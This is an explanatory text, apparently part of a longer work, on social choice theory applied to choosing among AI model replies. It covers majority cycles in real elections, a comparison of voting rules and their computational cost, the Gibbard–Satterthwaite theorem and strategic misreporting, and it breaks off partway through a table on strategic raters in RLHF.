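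Two of the 538 US elections had no Condorcet winner: a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, and the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) analyses the Minneapolis election in detail. Among the three leading candidates, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. If ten of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had done the reverse, there would have been no cycle.

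Minneapolis used *instant runoff voting*, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choices. Worlobah won. Arab would have won if 80 of her supporters had ranked Gordon first and her second, because Worlobah would then have been eliminated before Gordon. McCune and McCune knew of only one earlier US ranked-choice election in which losing support could have made a losing candidate win, or gaining support could have made the winner lose.

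*The Core of the Party System* (Desai and Kalandrakis, 2022), which uses the same kind of survey data, seems to contradict all this. It found a plausible Condorcet winner in only 83 of 196 surveys. The published version (Kalandrakis and Desai, 2025) put the share at 13.8%, or at most 42.3%. These results differ from Barbaro and Kurella's because of how each pair treats people who rate two parties equally. Barbaro and Kurella leave these people out of the comparison, whereas Desai and Kalandrakis require more than half of all respondents to prefer the winner.

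In a survey on the Dutch election of 2017, for example, 342 of 938 respondents preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 preferred the VVD. Barbaro and Kurella count that as a win for D66, which also beat every other party. But only 36% of the sample preferred D66 to the VVD, so D66 fails the stricter test of winning a majority of all respondents. In every survey, Desai and Kalandrakis did find at least one party that could plausibly be unbeaten, meaning that no majority of all respondents preferred another party to it. Their result is evidence of widespread indifference, not of cycles, but it does mean that a "majority preference" between two parties is often the preference of a minority of the voters.

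### Why random models predict more

For decades, most estimates of the frequency of cycles came from models. In the best-known one, the *impartial culture*, every voter picks a ranking at random. With three options and a very large electorate, each of the three majority contests is then close to a coin toss. There are eight combinations of results, and two of them are cycles, so if the contests were independent a cycle would occur 25% of the time. They are not independent, because each voter's own ranking is transitive. Of the three rankings that put A above B, only one also puts B above C. Allowing for this reduces the probability to

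1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.77%.

Song quotes the same figure, along with 6.25% for a related model. Cycles become more common in the impartial culture model as the number of candidates grows.

The problem is the assumption of perfect balance. Suppose instead that voters are drawn from a population in which 51% prefer A to B. With 100,000 voters, the chance that a majority prefers B is less than one in a billion. Even a slight lean settles a contest in a large electorate, so a cycle can persist only if the leans form a cycle. The title of a 2003 paper by Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, states the general result, which excludes populations whose preferences already form a cycle.

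Real voters also tend to have compatible preferences. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rate parties lower the further they see them from themselves on a left–right scale, and that they seldom rank the middle party last. In the Dutch case, only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that could easily have produced a cycle among the three closest parties. Majority rule can avoid cycles even if some voters' preferences are not single-peaked. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, describe simulations by Richard Niemi in which a transitive majority ranking became more likely as the share of single-peaked voters rose. Discussion before a vote may raise that share.

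These findings are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, because an election offers only a handful of parties, whereas the theorem covers every point in a continuous space. Desai and Kalandrakis illustrate the difference with five voters and four parties on a map. One party beats the other three, but a fifth party at a suitable point would beat it. The low frequency of cycles is therefore good evidence about short ballots but weaker evidence about open-ended choices, such as choosing among everything a language model could write.

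### Riker's argument against a popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker used both Arrow's theorem and McKelvey's to attack a common view of democracy. By "populism" he meant the idea that elections reveal what the people want and that governments ought to carry it out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Different reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and no rule is clearly the fairest.
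2. Cycles, agenda control and strategic voting allow politicians to manipulate results. Since outsiders see votes and not preferences, they cannot tell which results are products of manipulation.
3. An election result therefore cannot count as the will of the people.
4. Populism is therefore incoherent, and the value of voting lies only in the power to remove officials.

In its starkest form, which Cohen states in *Social Choice*, the worry about cycles is that when choices have two or more dimensions, everyone's preferences and majority rule together do not narrow down the outcome at all. The outcome depends on the order of votes and the rules for amendments.

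Gerry Mackie attacked the factual basis of the second premise in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Riker had reported cycles at turning points in American history, such as the 1840s fight in Congress over the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in territory taken from Mexico. Mackie reexamined these cases and argued that Riker had misjudged what the participants wanted, and that almost none of the cycles held up. He also argued that people's real preferences are similar enough that reasonable rules usually agree. The later survey and ballot data support Mackie on cycles in elections, but they are weaker evidence about legislatures, where members can add options more easily and vote in sequence.

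Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn questioned the step from the first two premises to the third in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). Riker assumed that a popular will must be something a voting rule constructs from preferences. But people may instead be voting on what would be best for everyone. In that case there is a right answer independent of the vote, and the result is evidence about it, which can be useful even if it is fallible. This reply works only for questions that have a right answer, and only if there is some reason to think that voters are better than chance at finding it.

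They also used the argument against Riker's own position. If election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of an official, and officials have little reason to fear being voted out for governing badly. Riker could answer that even an unreliable threat has some effect, but this would be a much weaker defence of voting than the one in his book.

Cohen also describes a different view, which the economist James Buchanan took in the 1950s. Buchanan denied that a society has preferences at all, and saw no reason to demand that its decisions be consistent. He argued that shifting majorities let a society try out competing policies and prevent one fixed majority from always ruling. On this view, Riker is right that there is no popular will, but democracy does not need one.

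### Disagreement without cycles

The first premise does not depend on cycles. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, beating Bob Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Kurt Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Montroll would also have won under the Borda count. Wright had the most first choices and would have won under plurality rule, but the actual election used instant runoff, and Kiss won. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, instant runoff eliminated the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich, first. Barbaro and Kurella found a more extreme case in Mexico's 2000 presidential election. Vicente Fox won by plurality, although in their data he loses to each rival head-to-head, and the Condorcet winner came third.

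How often this happens depends on which rules one compares. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner came first in 79% of presidential elections but was the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation, which does not aim to pick a single winner. Rules that use more of each voter's ranking agree far more often. The Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases. Song found that instant runoff did not pick the Condorcet winner in one of 172 US elections and 19 of 806 German surveys. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD), which analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024–25, also found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always elect the same candidate.

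Riker's first premise therefore survives in a weaker form. Much of the disagreement between voting rules comes from plurality rule, which ignores everything below a voter's first choice. This is a good reason to distrust plurality rule rather than voting in general. But some disagreement remains among rules that use full rankings, as it did for the 100 users, and the rankings alone don't determine which result to accept. A developer who announced one rule's result as "what our users want" would be omitting that the result also depended on the developer's choice of rule.

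## Voting rules compared, and what they cost to compute

The result can depend on the voting rule, so a developer needs to know how the rules differ. Most of the differences appear in the cycle among the 100 users, where the 35 who want the assistant to decline rank a plain verdict second.

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A: verdict | B: both sides | C: decline |
| 35 | C: decline | A: verdict | B: both sides |
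| 25 | B: both sides | C: decline | A: verdict |

As before, A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the *margins* are 50, 30 and 20.

### The main families

*Scoring rules* give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and add them up. Plurality rule gives points only for first place, and the Borda count lowers the points in equal steps from first place to last. Here A wins under both, with 115 Borda points to 95 for C and 90 for B. Instant runoff eliminates B first, and C then wins because B's supporters prefer C to A.

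*Condorcet methods* elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They differ in what they do with a cycle:

- *Copeland's rule* takes the number of contests each alternative wins and subtracts the number it loses. All three replies tie.
- *Minimax* elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is by 20, C's by 30 and B's by 50, so A wins.
- *Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts A over B and B over C, then rejects C over A. A wins.
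- *Schulze's method* also counts indirect wins. A chain of majorities is as strong as its narrowest margin, so the chain from A through B to C has strength 30, against 20 for C's direct win over A. A wins.
- *Split Cycle* discards C over A, the narrowest majority in the cycle, and elects any alternative that no remaining majority beats. A wins.

The last four agree because, in a three-way cycle with unequal margins, each in effect discards the narrowest majority. Todd and Volić compared minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method on the 16 public elections in their data that had no Condorcet winner. Apart from ties, the three methods always elected the same candidate.

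With four alternatives, these methods can differ. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) describe three alternatives that beat one another in a cycle by wide margins and each beat a fourth by a single vote. Minimax elects the fourth, a Condorcet loser, because all its defeats are narrow. Holliday and Pacuit also object that Schulze's method can exclude an alternative because of a rival that no majority prefers to it.

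*Kemeny's rule*, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, compares whole rankings. If n(x, y) is the number of people who prefer x to y, the score of a ranking r is

K(r) = Σ n(x, y), summed over all pairs in which r places x above y.

The ranking with the highest score wins, and it is also the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. For the 100 users, the ranking A, B, C scores 75 + 65 + 40 = 180. C, A, B scores 170, and the other four rankings score 150 or less.

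A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the alternatives. Let M(x, y) be x's margin over y, which is negative if x loses. A lottery p is maximal if

Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every alternative y.

In words, no alternative, and no other lottery, beats p on average. For the 100 users this gives three conditions:

- against A: 20p(C) − 50p(B) ≥ 0
- against B: 50p(A) − 30p(C) ≥ 0
- against C: 30p(B) − 20p(A) ≥ 0

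The only probabilities that meet all three conditions and add up to 1 are 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for C. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets half because A beats B so heavily. A lottery that gave B a high probability would lose badly to A, and only C beats A.

### Five tests

Theorists compare these rules by asking which of the following conditions they meet:

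- Condorcet consistency: the rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.
- Monotonicity: if some voters move the winner up and change nothing else, it still wins.
- Participation: if x wins and more people then vote, all of whom prefer x to y, the winner does not become y.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups both elect x, the combined group elects x too, possibly in a tie.
- Independence of clones: *clones* are alternatives that every voter ranks next to one another. Removing one of several clones must not change whether a given outsider wins, or whether any of the clones does.

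Holliday and Pacuit illustrate the clone test with Florida's 2000 presidential vote, in which George W. Bush had 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Gore and Nader would have been clones if Gore's voters had all ranked Nader second, Nader's had all ranked Gore second, and Bush's had all ranked Gore above Nader. With those rankings, Bush wins under plurality rule, but Gore would have won if Nader had not run. Instant runoff passes the test, because Nader's votes go to Gore. The Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because adding a clone can help a candidate. In the earlier 60/40 example, B wins once its clone C is added.

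| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Monotonicity | Participation | Reinforcement | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Borda | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Instant runoff | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | no | yes, if it treats ties carefully |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
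| Split Cycle | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | no | for rankings, not for winners | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | no | in a weak form | yes | yes |

For lotteries, monotonicity means that an alternative's probability never falls when a voter moves it up. In the three-way cycle, A's probability is the margin between B and C divided by the sum of all three margins. If a voter moves A from just below B to just above it, the sum grows and A's probability falls.

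### How instant runoff goes wrong

In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, instant runoff elected Bob Kiss instead of the Condorcet winner, Andy Montroll. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) also describes a failure of monotonicity in this election. Kiss would have lost if 750 of Kurt Wright's supporters, 450 who had ranked only Wright and 300 who had ranked Kiss second, had moved Kiss up to first place.

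| | Actual ballots | With 750 more first places for Kiss |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | 3,297 | 2,547 |
| Kiss | 2,982 | 3,732 |
| Montroll | 2,554 | 2,554 |
| Eliminated | Montroll | Wright |
| Final round | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,927 |

Kiss would have lost with the extra support, because he would have faced a stronger opponent in the final round. Wright was also a spoiler, since Montroll would have won if Wright had not run. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because Wright was not a clone of another candidate. The city later repealed the system.

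Such failures have been rare in American elections. Graham-Squire and McCune searched 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, because these failures can happen only in such elections. Instant runoff missed the Condorcet winner in two, failed monotonicity in four, and failed participation in one, Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress. If 5,400 voters who ranked Sarah Palin first, Nick Begich second and Mary Peltola third had stayed at home, Begich would have won instead of Peltola. The search may have missed a few cases, because no complete test exists for elections with partial rankings. A more common problem was a winner with less than half of all the votes cast, which happened in 95 of the 182 elections because many ballots ranked neither finalist.

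Instant runoff does much worse on reinforcement. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, analyse a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate that Cathy Giessel won by 7,883 to 5,953 over Roger Holland. The ballots can be split into two piles so that Holland wins both, or split differently so that the third candidate, Roselynn Cacy, wins both. This is a demanding test, since the piles need not match real districts. But the failure means in practice that officials cannot work out the result from precinct winners or first-choice totals, and have to bring the ballot data together. Head-to-head margins, by contrast, can simply be added across precincts. This counts against the view of IMD researchers that instant runoff has logistical advantages over Condorcet methods.

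Barring ties, instant runoff never elects a Condorcet loser, because that candidate would lose the final round to any opponent. It can still elect a candidate who is weak in other ways, such as the one with the lowest Borda score. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) put the chance of this at 5% or less in most of their three-candidate models, but much higher in some very polarised ones.

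On this evidence, instant runoff is a tolerable rule for elections with two or three serious candidates. We can infer little from it about choosing among dozens of similar replies, where the order of elimination would have many more chances to affect the result.

### Condorcet winners or participation

Every Condorcet method in the table fails participation in its full form, and this is no accident. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives and enough voters, no rule that always elects a single winner satisfies both Condorcet consistency and participation. The proof assumes a rule that satisfies both and derives a contradiction:

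1. Suppose P's worst defeat is by L votes, and P beats Q by more than L + 1. Then Q cannot be the winner. If it were, let L + 1 people join who rank Q first and P second. By participation, Q still wins. But P now beats every alternative, including Q, so P has to win.

2. Take 15 voters and four alternatives. Three voters rank them W, Z, Y, X; three rank them W, Z, X, Y; five rank them Z, X, Y, W; and four rank them X, Y, W, Z. W loses to X and to Y by 3 votes each and beats Z by 5, so by step 1 Z cannot win. Z's only defeat is that one by 5, and Z beats X and Y by 7 each, so X and Y cannot win either. The winner is W.

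3. Now four more people vote, with the ranking Y, W, X, Z. X's worst defeat is by 3 and X beats Y by 5, so Y cannot win. Y's worst defeat is by 5 and Y beats W by 7, so W cannot win. The winner is X or Z. All four newcomers prefer W to both, so the result violates participation.

The argument for keeping the participation criterion is that a vote should never harm the person who casts it. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2008, when it struck down part of the federal electoral law because a party could lose seats by gaining votes.

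Holliday and Pacuit reply that the condition is too strong. The four new voters prefer W to X and Z, but they also prefer Y to W. Their ballots widen Y's win over W from 3 votes to 7, which is why W no longer wins. Holliday and Pacuit would keep two narrower conditions. Under *positive involvement*, new voters who rank a winner first must not make it lose, and under *negative involvement*, new voters who rank a loser last must not make it win. Split Cycle and minimax meet both conditions, while ranked pairs and Schulze's method meet neither.

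The conflict also requires a cycle or a tie. If x is the Condorcet winner and the newcomers all prefer x to y, then y still loses to x, so y cannot become the Condorcet winner. Elections rarely have cycles, so a Condorcet method's failure of participation matters little in practice.

### Reinforcement, clones and lotteries

The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are essentially the only rules for choosing winners that satisfy reinforcement, treat voters equally, treat alternatives equally and let a sufficiently large group outweigh a small one. Instant runoff and deterministic Condorcet methods therefore fail reinforcement.

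Nine voters are enough to show that reinforcement conflicts with Condorcet consistency. In a group of six, two people rank B, A, C; two rank A, C, B; and two rank C, B, A. The three alternatives are symmetrical, so a rule that treats voters and alternatives equally must declare a three-way tie. In a second group of three, two people rank A, B, C and one ranks B, A, C, which makes A the Condorcet winner. A wins or ties in both groups, so by reinforcement A should be among the winners when the groups combine. But in the combined group, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet method elects B alone. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) reports that nine is the smallest number of voters for which the two conditions conflict with three alternatives.

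The Borda count elects A, by 11 points to 10. The mathematician Donald Saari has defended this kind of result by arguing that a balanced group like the first six voters should cancel out. A supporter of Condorcet would answer that five of the nine voters prefer B to A, however they are grouped. Saari's argument is stronger if the aim is to weigh all the evidence in the ballots, and the Condorcet argument is stronger if the winner must not lose a head-to-head vote against any rival.

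Rules that produce rankings can avoid the conflict. Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies strong versions of both conditions for whole rankings.

Reinforcement and independence of clones also conflict. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild conditions, no deterministic rule satisfies both. Maximal lotteries satisfy both, and they are the only rule that satisfies reinforcement together with a stronger clone condition, which also specifies how clones divide their probability. They satisfy reinforcement because margins add when two groups combine, so a lottery that no alternative beats in either group is also unbeaten in the combined group. They also satisfy a weak form of participation. If we draw one result from the lottery with a voter's ballot and another from the lottery without it, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the first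 as the second.

The drawback of maximal lotteries is randomness. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that a maximal lottery leaves the choice to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, but they still expect strong objections to its use in a major political election. The 2022 school board race in Oakland shows why. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The maximal lottery would give Hutchinson a 62% chance of the seat, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, even though Manigo had the fewest first choices and her only win was narrow.

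Brandl and colleagues consider lotteries more acceptable for small decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. They also point out that the probabilities can stand for shares of time or money. An assistant that answers the same question thousands of times fits this description fairly well, since each possible answer would be given in a share of the conversations. But users who compare their answers may reasonably ask why they differ.

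### What winners cost to compute

Most of these rules are quick to compute. Scoring rules need one pass through the ballots. Rules based on head-to-head contests need a table of margins, which has m(m − 1)/2 entries for m alternatives, or 4,950 for 100. The time needed to find a winner from the table grows roughly as m² for Copeland and minimax, and as m³ for the usual Schulze algorithm. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that linear programming finds an exact maximal lottery in polynomial time.

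Kemeny's rule and *Dodgson's rule* are much harder to compute. Dodgson's rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. Among the 100 users, A needs 11 swaps, C needs 16 and B needs 26. With three alternatives, anyone can apply both rules by hand, since Kemeny's rule requires comparing only six possible rankings. But ten alternatives have 3,628,800 rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 quintillion.

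John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the winner under either rule is *NP-hard*. This means that a method that is fast in every case would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with four voters.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and real cases are often much easier. For 20 alternatives, an algorithm that builds the best ranking from smaller sets of alternatives considers only about a million sets. Nadja Betzler, Robert Bredereck and Rolf Niedermeier reported in 2014 that they had computed exact Kemeny rankings within milliseconds for real data with more than 100 alternatives, by first splitting off the parts on which voters largely agreed. For Dodgson's rule, Christopher Homan and Lane Hemaspaandra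 showed in 2006 that a simple procedure almost always finds the winner if votes are random and voters far outnumber alternatives.

A Kemeny ranking can also be approximated. The voter's ranking that disagrees least with all the others has at most twice the minimum total disagreement. In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a polynomial-time method that gets as close to the minimum as one likes, although it slows down steeply as the precision increases. An approximate ranking is good enough for ordering search results but can be a poor way to choose a single winner. For the 100 users, the ranking C, A, B has 8% more disagreements than the best one, but under it the assistant would decline instead of giving a verdict. People who doubt an exact Kemeny result also have no quick general way to verify that it is the best ranking.

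The difficulty of computing a result depends mainly on the number of alternatives, and even millions of participants add little to it. Each server can count its own users' pairwise preferences and send in the totals, and the table of margins stays the same size however many people vote. But a million possible replies would give about 500 billion head-to-head contests, too many for anyone to judge, so even the quick rules would lack most of their input long before NP-hardness became the main problem.

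A developer therefore has to draw up a shortlist or train a model to predict people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reviews attempts to train a neural network as the voting rule itself, and warns that the properties such a network learns are fragile. Every rule in the table is feasible to compute for a shortlist of 20 replies. Independence of clones is then especially important, because a language model can easily fill the list with 19 wordings of one reply and a single alternative.

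## Strategic misreporting of preferences

Every rule so far is applied to ballots as submitted, but people can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot. In the original preferences of the 100 users, 40 rank the replies A (verdict), B (both sides), C (decline); 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A.

Under plurality rule, A wins with 40 votes, the worst result for the 35 voters who rank C first. If they all vote for B instead, B wins by 60 to 40, though sixteen of them switching would be enough. If everyone votes sincerely in a runoff, C wins, the worst result for the 40 voters who rank A first. If eight of them put B first, the first-round totals become 35 for C, 33 for B and 32 for A. A is eliminated, and B beats C by 65 to 35.

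A lie can also backfire. Suppose the 35 try to help C under the Borda count by ranking B last. Their ballots become C, A, B, which creates the cycle described in the comparison of voting rules. The Borda count then elects A, the reply they like least.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting a preference, whatever the others do.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost no voting rule has this property. Suppose a rule takes a ranking from each person, accepts every possible combination of rankings and always elects exactly one alternative. If at least three alternatives can win and the rule is strategy-proof, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same person's favourite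 among the possible winners always wins. With only two alternatives, majority rule is strategy-proof, because voting for the alternative you like less can only help that alternative win.

One proof turns the voting rule into a social welfare function and then applies Arrow's theorem. Assume for simplicity that every alternative can win and that nobody is indifferent.

1. If x wins and one person changes their ballot without moving x below anything it was above, x still wins. Suppose z won instead. If the old ballot ranks z above x, a person with that true ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranks x above z, so does the new one, and a person whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old ballot.

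2. If everybody ranks x first, x wins. Some profile elects x, and people can move from it to any profile with x on top without x ever falling. Likewise, if x and y fill everybody's top two places, one of them wins. If z won, everybody could put x above y without affecting z, and z would still win although everybody now ranked x first. The same holds for three alternatives in the top three places.

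3. Now build a collective ranking. To compare x and y, let everybody lift both to the top of their ballots, keeping the two in the same order, and see which wins. By step 2 this ranking satisfies the Pareto principle. By step 1 the order of the other alternatives makes no difference, so it satisfies IIA. It also has no cycles. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, everybody could lift all three to the top. One of them would win, say x. Everybody could then move y to third place and x would still win, so x would rank above z after all.

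4. By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking has a dictator. If the voting rule elected w when the dictator preferred t, then lifting w and t would leave w the winner, so w would rank above t against the dictator's wishes. The voting rule therefore always elects the dictator's favourite.

Rules that allow spoilers and rules that reward lying thus tend to share the same weakness. In the earlier Borda example, 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, so B wins by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 swap B and C, B drops to 119 and A wins, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

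### How much a lie can achieve

The theorem guarantees that somebody has a reason to lie in at least one profile. It does not establish how common such profiles are or whether that person could recognise one. For instance, none of the 100 users can change the plurality result alone.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved a lower limit on how rare the opportunities can be. If n voters rank k alternatives at random, and a rule differs from every unmanipulable rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles, somebody can manipulate at least this share of profiles:

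ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

For 100 voters and three alternatives, that is less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰, too small to be a practical guarantee. Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that the share shrinks only polynomially, not exponentially, as voters and alternatives increase, and did not try to make the number realistic. For three alternatives, Ehud Friedgut and colleagues had already proved a much better lower bound, proportional to ε⁶/n. Both results assume random rankings, an assumption that also made majority cycles look more common than they are.

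Voting rules also differ in how much a voter can gain by lying. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting how many extra honest copies of a ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to do as well as with the best lie. With 100 voters and a shortlist of 20 replies, the number is 18 under the Borda count, about 50 under plurality and about 99 under instant runoff. The Borda figure is two less than the number of alternatives, however many people vote. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every alternative win can guarantee a lower figure for electorates of every size.

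This result is surprisingly good given the Borda count's reputation, but it measures only the size of the advantage from lying, and lies that help the voter are easy to find under Borda. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count comparatively easily and had more difficulty with instant runoff.

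Strategic voting can backfire when many voters do it at once. Faliszewski and Procaccia, in *AI's War on Manipulation*, describe a Borda election in which 104 voters rank L, B, U, 98 rank B, L, U and 7 rank U, B, L. If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 307 points, against 306 for L and 14 for U. But if the voters in both large groups rank their main rival last, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

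### Rules that use chance

A rule can avoid the theorem's result by choosing at random. Under *random dictatorship*, one ballot is drawn at random and its top choice wins. For the 100 users, the assistant would have a 40% chance of giving a verdict, a 25% chance of setting out both sides and a 35% chance of declining. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot then gives the voter their favourite option.

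Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that never pick an alternative if everybody prefers some other one. *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (2026) cites this result for rules that turn strict rankings into lotteries. Voters may have unequal chances of being the dictator, but the designer must fix those chances in advance. A rule is strategy-proof here if misreporting never raises a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities underlie the ranking. Maximal lotteries also avoid alternatives that everybody likes less than another, but they are not random dictatorships, so they must sometimes reward misreporting.

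The drawback is that compromises do badly. B is the Condorcet winner among the 100 users and nobody's last choice, yet it is the least likely of the three to be chosen. If nobody ranked it first, it would have no chance.

Other lotteries give compromises a better chance but can choose an option that everybody dislikes. One rule draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them, which would give B a two-thirds chance of winning and C a one-third chance. It is strategy-proof because each vote involves only two options, but everybody may dislike both of them. Another rule gives each alternative a probability proportional to its Borda points, about 42% for B. *Optimal Voting* (2026) notes that such randomised scoring rules are strategy-proof. It proves that random dictatorship has the highest expected welfare among them if voters' preferences are independent and no alternative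 is favoured in advance. This result is an average over possible electorates, so a group that values its second choices highly could do better with the Borda version.

### Medians

Restricting preferences helps too. If they are single-peaked, a group can ask each person for their favourite point and choose the median. Suppose five users want caution levels of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The user who wants 8 would prefer a level above the median of 5, but reporting 10 wouldn't change the median, and reporting anything below 5 would lower it. If the group used the average instead, the same user could raise the result from 5.4 to 5.8 by reporting 10.

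Hervé Moulin extended this idea in 1980 by adding fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and taking the median of them all. He showed that rules of this kind, with one phantom fewer than there are people, are the only rules based on favourite points that are strategy-proof and efficient and treat everyone equally. With phantoms at 0, 0, 10 and 10, the five users get the ordinary median. With phantoms at 0, 0, 0 and 10, they get 3, the second-lowest request. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that if people report a range instead of a point, the same three conditions leave only the plain median, and only for an odd number of people.

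When a choice has several dimensions, a group can take the median on each one, and this stays strategy-proof if people judge each dimension independently. But preferences may interact, as when someone wants a long answer only if it is also cautious. Kim Border and James Jordan showed in the 1980s that even slight interactions can make dictatorship the only strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity.

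### Making lies hard to compute

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed a different defence. A rule that can be manipulated in principle might still be safe if working out which lie to tell takes too long.

They first found that many rules offer no such protection. A manipulator who knows all the other ballots puts the desired winner first, then fills each lower place in turn with any alternative that can go there without overtaking that winner. This quick procedure finds a successful ballot, if there is one, under plurality, the Borda count, minimax and Copeland's rule. It fails for a variant of Copeland's rule, used in chess, that breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten. Under this variant, placing a candidate higher can help its rivals indirectly, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved that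 finding a successful ballot is NP-hard. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, whose one-winner form is instant runoff.

As with computing Kemeny rankings, NP-hardness means only that some cases are difficult. With three alternatives there are six possible ballots, and a manipulator can try them all. With more alternatives, most cases still seem to be easy. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports millions of simulated elections, almost all of which were easy either to manipulate or to prove unmanipulable. The theorem of Mossel and Rácz adds only theoretical support. It holds even if the manipulator only reorders four neighbouring alternatives on a ballot, so when all ballots are random, the chance that a random reordering succeeds also shrinks only polynomially. But the lower bound they prove on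 this chance is again far too small to show that trial and error would work in practice.

Voters' ignorance of each other's ballots probably protects against strategic misreporting better than computational difficulty does. The 35 users need to know that C will lose before they abandon it.

### Whether manipulation is a bad thing

In both opening examples, lying replaced a worse winner with the Condorcet winner. Manipulation can also be defended because it lets the result reflect how strongly voters feel, which rankings leave out. If the 35 users think a verdict would be dangerous, they have a strong reason to study the likely vote and coordinate on B, while the 40 won't bother to respond if they barely care.

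But effort also depends on information, organisation and a willingness to lie, so the rule favours people who have these over equally concerned users who don't. The ballots also no longer record what people want, so nobody can later check whether the result served them. A group that wants to count intensity can ask about it more directly, although rating ballots encourage exaggeration and quadratic voting has to charge people for strong votes. So while the intensity argument is a reason to tolerate some manipulation, it doesn't give a group much reason to prefer a manipulable rule.

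### Raters who want to steer a model

People who rate a model's answers can misreport too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k raters who each compare n pairs of answers. Each answer has d numerical features, and a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. A strategic rater compares answers as if they had different weights from their real ones. The developer sees only the comparisons and wants to maximise the raters' average reward.

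In one of their examples, rater 1 values only the first feature and rater 2 only the second.

| Answer | Features | Reward to rater 1 | Reward to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
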